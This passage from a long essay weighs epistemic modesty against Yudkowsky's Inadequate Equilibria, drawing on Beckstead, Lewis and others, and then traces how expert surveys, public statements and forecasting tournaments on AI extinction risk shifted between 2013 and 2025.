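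Even if Yudkowsky was right about Japan, this is a weak objection to Beckstead, who never told people to defer to whoever holds an official post. Trustworthy people who had heard the economists' criticisms might well have agreed with them. Yudkowsky also had not worked out the better policy himself. He had followed economics bloggers, including Scott Sumner, and trusted those whose earlier predictions had come true. He compares this to picking the winner of a 50-kilometre race, which is much easier than winning it. Sumner, however, is Lewis's example of someone who keeps two credences. In a passage Lewis quotes, Sumner says he argues for his own theories, but a dictator should implement the consensus policy because "there is nothing special about our view".

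Yudkowsky's other well-known example is his wife's severe winter depression, which the small light boxes that doctors recommend had not helped. He put up 130 bright bulbs for about $600, without first finding any study of the idea, and her symptoms mostly went away that winter. The experiment was cheap and they would soon know the result, so it fits an exception that Beckstead had already made for bets with a large upside and little downside. The example is a better objection to anyone who would have taken the lack of studies as a reason not to try than it is to Beckstead.

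Yudkowsky also warns against finding inadequacy everywhere, and admits he has done so himself. He once bet $25 at even odds that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, after experiments had ruled out 90% of the masses it could have. If every mass was equally likely, this result cut the odds that the particle existed to a tenth of what they had been, so the bet was reasonable only for someone whose initial odds were no more than about 10 to 1. He lost, and decided that theoretical physics deserved more trust than he had given it.

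### Evidence about one's own reliability

A critic could reply to examples like these that crackpots also think they have found a mistake the experts missed. Yudkowsky answers that a good reasoner uses all the available evidence, including evidence about their own reliability. Someone who has studied probability and practised correcting their biases should ask how accurate people with that training are, which is much more relevant than the accuracy of everyone who merely thinks they reason well.

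He thinks modesty forbids this, and sums up the prohibition as "Rule M". The rule applies to a broad class of people, such as everyone who believes their way of reasoning is above average. Some of them rely on the Bible and others on Bayes's rule, the formula for updating credences on evidence, and most believe they are more reliable than the rest of the class. Under the rule, each of them should assume they are only as reliable as the class average and ignore whatever distinguishes their own way of reasoning.

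Yudkowsky argues that Rule M leads to absurd results. Suppose a third of the moments in which people believe they are awake occur in dreams. Under Rule M, you should now have a credence of 1/3 that you are asleep, since dreamers also think they can tell the difference. But you can test this by reading a page of print twice. If it reads the same both times, and that is 100 times as likely when you are awake as when you are dreaming, the odds that you are awake rise from 2:1 to 200:1. Some dreamers will wrongly think they have passed the same test, but it is still useful to people who are awake. In Yudkowsky's other example, the first superintelligent machine would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient, because everyone who had previously believed themselves superintelligent was deluded.

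These examples refute Rule M, but neither Beckstead nor Lewis holds that rule. Lewis gives more weight to people with better judgement or more knowledge, and asks anyone who rejects the experts' view to say how they are better than the experts. Beckstead said people could be about as selective as they liked in choosing elites, within the limits he had already set. One critic in the 2013 thread replied that they might agree with this. The critic apologised, explaining that they had heard people forbid such choices "because outside view" so often that they had assumed Beckstead was doing the same.

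Beckstead's view conflicts with Yudkowsky's when the evidence of someone's reliability is private. If a person's training has convinced them that they reason unusually well, but would not convince a broad group of trustworthy people, Yudkowsky would have them give that evidence full weight, while Beckstead would have them give it only the weight that the group would. Neither policy is absurd, but Beckstead's wastes some good evidence and Yudkowsky's is risky for people who overrate their training.

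Yudkowsky answers this worry about misuse with Flon's Law, a saying among programmers that nobody will ever invent a language in which it is hard to write bad code. He thinks it is equally pointless to look for rules of reasoning that a crackpot cannot abuse. He had made the same comparison in his 2013 comment on Beckstead's essay, complaining that much of it had the "B&D-nature". Programmers use "B&D" to describe languages with strict rules meant to prevent bad programs.

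The law is a good reply to anyone who rejects a principle merely because a crackpot could misuse it. It is less effective against Beckstead, whose aim was to help ordinary careful people avoid their own blind spots. Trying to persuade a wide range of capable people could make bad arguments rarer, just as some programming languages make certain mistakes rarer even though none prevents bad code.

In *Hero Licensing* (2017), a supplement to the book, Yudkowsky imagines a conversation in 2010 with a critic called Pat Modesto. In it, Yudkowsky is starting a Harry Potter story and gives himself about a 10% chance of a success as great as writing the most reviewed of the more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its site. Pat thinks even 0.1% would be generous. Yudkowsky complains that people like Pat can always find a group of similar projects that mostly failed. He also objects to their saying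 that being wrong feels just like being right, because they could say this just as easily to someone who is right, so it gives no evidence either way.

The story did become that successful, and his estimate made this outcome 100 times as likely as Pat's did. That would be impressive if he had written down the 10% in 2010. But he wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he already knew how the story had done, and he chose this project as his example.

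### When Yudkowsky defers

Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He once spent about two months with colleagues writing a script that local groups could use to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent. His colleague Anna Salamon thought they should try an improvised lesson on some volunteers. He explained why he disagreed. She understood his reasons but kept her view, and he went ahead with the script. When an experienced group leader read the finished version, it failed miserably.

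Yudkowsky already knew that Salamon was often right. He was surprised that she had heard his reasons, still disagreed, and been right, in a case where his usual way of judging who was thinking more clearly had favoured him. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her once each knows the other's view, because he thinks something like the conditions of the agreement theorems actually holds between them. He is similarly hesitant to disagree with the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

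Yudkowsky argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* that the usual forms of modesty would not have helped him, because there was no majority to follow and outsiders would have said that he had a better record than Salamon of teaching these skills. This objection applies to Beckstead as well as to stronger forms of modesty, because Yudkowsky had learned something about Salamon that widely accepted signs of trustworthiness did not show. Still, Beckstead would also have told him to consult more widely, and many experienced teachers would probably have suggested trying out a lesson before spending two months on it.

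### Belief in God

Yudkowsky once asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God, as most people do. The man answered, "No. Just no." Yudkowsky asked why he himself couldn't say "just no" to theories of quantum mechanics he rejected. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, he argues that a modest person has to average their view with everyone else's, which might give them a credence in God of about 80%. If they refuse, they are trusting their own judgement about when to disagree. They could defer only to members of the US National Academy of Sciences, most of whom don't believe in God, but a believer could just as well defer to priests.

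Beckstead discussed religion four years earlier in *Common sense as a prior*. His proposal did not require averaging everyone's beliefs. He thought the most trustworthy people were much more likely to be atheists than the general population, and cited a 1998 survey in which only 7% of responding members of the National Academy reported believing in God. He also argued that believers disagree about what God is, that few people try hard to be accurate about religion, and that those who do are more often atheists. In his experience, religious people also became atheists much more often than atheists became religious.

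The survey is limited evidence, because people who do not report belief may be agnostics rather than atheists, and Beckstead accepted that scientists are probably unrepresentative of trustworthy people in general. When Yudkowsky pointed out in the comments that someone in the street might name theologians or the Catholic Church as the real authorities, Beckstead replied that the graduates he had in mind would give the scientists' views reasonable weight but would not start from those views alone. He was unsure whether these graduates would think theologians had tried hard to find out if God exists. Most of his other points came from personal experience, and he said they felt "uncomfortably close to lousy contrarian excuses".

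Beckstead concluded that most religious people should be much less confident, as should atheists who have not tried hard to get the answer right, but that someone with strong signs of having thought carefully could be fairly sure that God does not exist. He also admitted that it would be hard to persuade intelligent believers, so his usual test gives little support to a confident atheist.

Yudkowsky's objection therefore affects Beckstead's version, because it shows that Beckstead used a good deal of his own judgement to reach an answer he found acceptable. But Beckstead had said in advance that the framework is less helpful on religion, and a few bad results do not show that a rough guideline is useless elsewhere. The objection is more serious for Finney's majoritarianism, which seems to favour religious belief.

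Lewis has less room for exceptions, and he accepts the uncomfortable result of putting the probability that God exists at about 0.1. He mostly discounts the world's many believers because they did not form their beliefs independently, and he also discounts philosophers of religion because believers may be more likely to enter the field. But some believers are very good reasoners, so he does not think he can go much closer to zero. This avoids Yudkowsky's choice between 80% and "just no", but Lewis had to decide for himself whose opinions to discount. He admits that such decisions increasingly resemble taking the inside view and leave room to fudge the answer.

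### Who has the better record?

Yudkowsky says he would take modesty very seriously if he saw its advocates outperform other people. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who reviewed the book, thought this was the wrong test, because the point of modesty is to avoid disasters, and nobody becomes famous for that. Alexander's father used to come out of sales presentations convinced that he should buy a time-share, part-ownership of a holiday home. Each time, his family reminded him that everyone who bought one regretted it, and he didn't buy.

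Yudkowsky suspects that much of modesty's appeal comes from fear of failure and a wish to stop people rising above their station. Alexander thought it more likely that people were misapplying a rule that is often right. He accepted that the book's readers might be unusually rational, but compared its advice to an investment guide that tells readers to buy lots of shares but is meant only for Warren Buffett. The advice may be good for Buffett, but other readers still need to know whether they are like him.

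Before the book's main argument against modesty appeared, Lewis had already responded to the claim that the world is full of expert failures. He argued that showing experts are biased is not enough, because an amateur may share the bias and lack the experts' other advantages. Drug companies, for example, want to sell their products, but they still find it easier to produce good evidence for a drug that works. Lewis had also looked at people with a reputation for being right against the consensus, and thought they did better than chance but were still wrong more often than not. He thought their dissent should reduce other people's confidence in the consensus without making them abandon it. He lists no predictions to support his estimate of the dissenters' record, so it is an impression, as are many of Yudkowsky's claims about the harm modesty does.

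One reader suggested that Yudkowsky settle the matter by entering a forecasting tournament, since in research on these tournaments, careful combinations of many forecasts beat almost every individual forecaster. Another replied that both sides already agree on trusting people with good records. Tournament questions are mostly short-term and soon resolved, whereas modest and immodest people disagree mainly about questions on which nobody has much of a record yet.

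## Whose judgement to trust about AI risk

In 2013 hardly any prominent people had said that AI might destroy humanity, so Beckstead's proposal was unwelcome to those who believed it might. The proposal allowed little confidence in LessWrong's more unusual views. Beckstead applied the same standard to his own work, writing in the comments on *Common sense as a prior* that if speculative research on the very long-run future could not win broad support from impressive people, that would count against doing it.

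### The 2013 argument about elites

Yudkowsky expected AI researchers to fail at making AI safe, and he cited the many-worlds dispute as evidence. He chose physics because readers would expect experts to be most reliable there. He argued that if physicists mishandled the interpretation of quantum mechanics, AI researchers would not do better with AI safety. Both problems call for philosophical reasoning, and wrong answers to either are hard to detect quickly. He also thought that the AI problem was harder, and that researchers who decided their own work should slow down might lose their chance of tenure.

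Beckstead replied that little depended on the physicists' answer, since the interpretations are hard to tell apart by experiment, and that people might reason better if the fate of the world were at stake. He also asked why Yudkowsky's argument would not have predicted that the founders of the United States would botch the constitution, since they too had to reason philosophically, without quick feedback and with imperfect incentives. When a commenter asked what he would expect to see if amateurs usually botched such things, Beckstead said only that many governments seemed pretty good to him.

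Even if Yudkowsky was right about physics, physicists' mistake on a question they mostly ignore is weak evidence about how AI researchers will treat a danger they are creating. But Beckstead's reply has a weakness too, because he had said himself that people try hardest to be accurate when it is in their present interest, and in 2013 most AI researchers thought the danger, if any, was decades away. His reply therefore becomes stronger as powerful AI gets closer. Yudkowsky scoffed at the idea that people who reasoned carelessly about a distant danger would raise their standards as it approached.

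Sinick thought the world's elites would handle AI risk well. He noted that countries had built more than 10,000 nuclear weapons but used only two in war. He also argued that an AI disaster would threaten people alive today, so leaders would want to prevent it even if they didn't care about the far future, and he believed that powerful people were becoming more rational and better informed. A commenter objected that the near misses of the Cold War were hardly reassuring, and Sinick answered that he would still have expected worse. He accepted that AI might kill everyone even if leaders did about as well as anyone could, but he thought outsiders could do little to reduce the risk in that case.

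Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded, set out a similar case for hope. He credited its outline to his colleague Carl Shulman. According to this argument, if AI improved gradually, leaders would see it coming and take precautions. Muehlhauser was not much comforted. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signs at more than 10%, and he thought leaders often fail to act even with plenty of warning. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, he answered "probably not" to the question of whether elites would manage the arrival of AI just fine.

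Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, the transcript of an October 2013 meeting, shows an informed listener accepting some of the arguments and doubting others, a mixed result by Beckstead's persuasion test. Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change. Dario Amodei, who later became head of the AI company Anthropic, agreed that an error in a system that rewrites itself could change its goals. But he doubted that a system would be dangerous just because it contained parts nobody fully understood, such as a neural network that recognises images.

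### Finding the experts

Beckstead's elites would defer to specialists, but it was unclear who the specialists on AI risk were. AI researchers were the natural candidates, and a few people had asked for their views. In a series of early interviews, most respondents thought it implausible that human-level AI would cause human extinction, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome an average probability of 18%, but the average was 8% among the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors.

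Muehlhauser thought the outcome would most likely be extremely bad, so he disagreed with the leading researchers in the poll. But in *Is my view contrarian?* (2014), he questioned whether they were the right people to ask. They knew a great deal about current methods but had usually read and thought little about long-term effects. The people who had studied those effects, himself included, had no recognised qualification and no special record of forecasting them. As far as he knew, none of them had even stood out in forecasting tournaments on short-term political and technological questions.

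He also worried about self-selection. If mostly people who already fear AI specialize in studying the danger, their agreement is weak evidence that it is real. Muehlhauser had pointed out that most specialists in arguments about God believed in God before they knew the arguments, and a commenter said the same of specialists in AI risk. Another commenter replied that parents don't raise children to fear AI, so most people must hear some argument before they believe in the danger. This makes agreement among AI risk specialists stronger evidence than agreement among specialists in arguments about God, but it doesn't give the AI risk specialists a forecasting record.

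When Muehlhauser could find no obviously trustworthy group of experts, he stopped trying to decide whether his view was contrarian and stayed very uncertain about it. He also quoted Karnofsky, who found it worrying when people who thought like him but had studied a subject more believed he was wrong. By that standard, the poll of AI researchers was a smaller problem for Muehlhauser than his impression that he was unusually pessimistic even among the careful thinkers who had considered the question at length.

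### How informed opinion moved

Yudkowsky's own persuasion test was much weaker than Beckstead's. He said it would be a grave warning sign if he could not convince any physicists of his views on AI, but he didn't expect to convince most of the professors at MIT.

AI risk soon passed the weaker test. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), Scott Alexander recalled that in about 2007 people told him to come back when anyone but internet crackpots believed in the danger. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said they were concerned, the objection became that no real AI experts were worried. Alexander answered with a list of experts who had taken the possibility of superhuman AI or its dangers seriously, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. He chose them because they had expressed such views, so the list cannot show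 how common those views were. He also thought the two sides disagreed less than newspapers suggested. Sceptics mostly said that human-level AI was a long way off and that banning research would be foolish, and the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed with both.

The next year Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, had a one-question survey sent to 193 distinguished researchers, asking when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 67% expected it to be more than 25 years away. Etzioni presented this as evidence that experts did not see a threat, but he had not asked them whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

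Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts did ask about danger when they surveyed researchers who had published at leading conferences. The median probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% in their 2016 survey and 5% again in their 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. Most of the people invited did not reply, so worried researchers may be overrepresented. But the surveys give no sign that the profession dismissed the danger in 2016 and accepted it in 2023.

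Public statements changed much more. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun did not sign and continued to dismiss such fears. That November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that the most advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm.

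In January 2025 experts were still deeply divided over whether people might lose control of AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired and 30 countries backed. Some thought this implausible and others thought it likely. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

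By 2023, the claim that AI might cause human extinction and deserved serious attention had passed something close to Beckstead's test. The coalition behind it included leading scientists, company heads and governments, although the companies had their own reasons for calling their products immensely powerful. The claim that disaster is nearly certain had not passed, since a person who put the risk at 1% could sign the 2023 statement as readily as one who put it at 99%. Yudkowsky's estimate was close to the higher figure by 2022. Someone who followed Beckstead and relied on the surveys would have put the risk much nearer 5%.

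### Arguments or visible progress?

Beckstead's question was what elites would believe if they had *your* evidence, and nobody in 2013 had seen the language models of 2023. How much the elites' later agreement supports the worried minority of 2013 therefore depends on what changed elites' minds. If the arguments alone did, a well-informed person could have expected the change in 2013 and already given the danger more weight. If the new models did, the later agreement is much weaker evidence about what elites would have thought in 2013.

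Karnofsky is the best example of someone who changed his mind early. In 2012 he published a long criticism of Yudkowsky's institute and its arguments about AI. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) explains why he came to take the risk much more seriously, years before chatbots made AI's progress obvious to the public. Many of Beckstead's ideas came from him, so he was hardly inclined to accept strange conclusions too quickly. But unlike most of the elite, he had spent years in close contact with people who were worried about AI.

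Visible progress in AI was decisive for Hinton. He said in 2023 that he used to think AI more capable than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio similarly cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers thought there was an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task also moved closer, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, while the median probability of disaster stayed the same. Many researchers may have thought all along that the danger was possible, and started to speak about it when it seemed close.

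Leaders did pay attention once the signs were visible, which is roughly what Shulman argued would happen and Yudkowsky doubted. Muehlhauser's doubts were mainly about a separate question, whether leaders would then do enough.

### A tournament in place of a prediction

Near the end of the 2013 thread, Yudkowsky asked Beckstead to use elite common sense to make a testable near-term prediction that LessWrong would find bold. He suggested his own doubts about the Higgs boson would have been a good opportunity. Beckstead couldn't think of anything very good and asked whether Yudkowsky had a prediction that Beckstead would find bold, but neither of them produced one.

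Muehlhauser's more practical idea was to have teams of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, work on long-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute did something like this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over about four months, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams, with prizes for good forecasts and persuasive explanations. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

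The debates hardly narrowed these gaps. This is a problem for Beckstead, because both groups were trustworthy by widely accepted signs and had good reasons to try to be accurate. The persuasion test could not show which group was right. The institute later brought together 22 people with more extreme views, who spent weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, both close to where they had started.

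In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Overall, the experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. An AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across four questions about AI's performance on difficult tests, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

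The mathematics result was about 3.7 times as probable on the experts' forecast as on the superforecasters'. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally about the speed of AI progress should therefore have come to trust the experts noticeably more on that question. But a forecaster can underestimate the speed of progress and still be right that AI will not kill everyone. The check did not show that the more accurate forecasters were systematically more or less worried about extinction, so it did not settle the main disagreement.

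### Deferring to Yudkowsky

People in effective altruism already took AI risk seriously, but found it hard to decide whose judgement to trust among those who had studied it. In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay saying, in effect, that humanity was almost certain to die and could only hope to do so with dignity. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thought the essay frightened people mainly because of who had written it, since it contained few new arguments. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject.

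Garfinkel's evidence was Yudkowsky's record of predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity to arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by about 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers creating such a system with little computing power, "a brain in a box in a basement". When Hanson pressed him, he suggested that economic output could then plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. Garfinkel noted that AI had since advanced by using enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fitted Hanson's side of the debate better.

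Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. In later comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, he conceded that he had not properly supported his main claim and had done little to weigh the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject and his role in working out the original arguments. But he still thought the record showed a tendency towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He argued that although many people write something foolish at 20, few start an organisation because they expect a new technology to kill everyone within about a decade.

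Another researcher replied that anyone who breaks new ground will make some bad predictions, and that people with cleaner records had mostly never made a big claim. Effective altruists had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and the researcher thought this was stronger evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. The researcher also warned that judging people by their records favours those who report only what they believe after deferring to others. A community that did this would defer to people who were already deferring to others, and would ignore the few who had new ideas.

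Garfinkel answered that being unusually original is different from having unusually reliable credences. This seems right. The movement's change of mind is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's next argument carefully, because his earlier ones persuaded many people who had started out sceptical. But most of them came to believe that the danger was real, not that disaster was nearly certain, so their agreement gives little support to the probability he assigns. Garfinkel thought this probability had become the important question, since a community that already takes AI risk seriously will make very different choices if the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% than if it is 99%.
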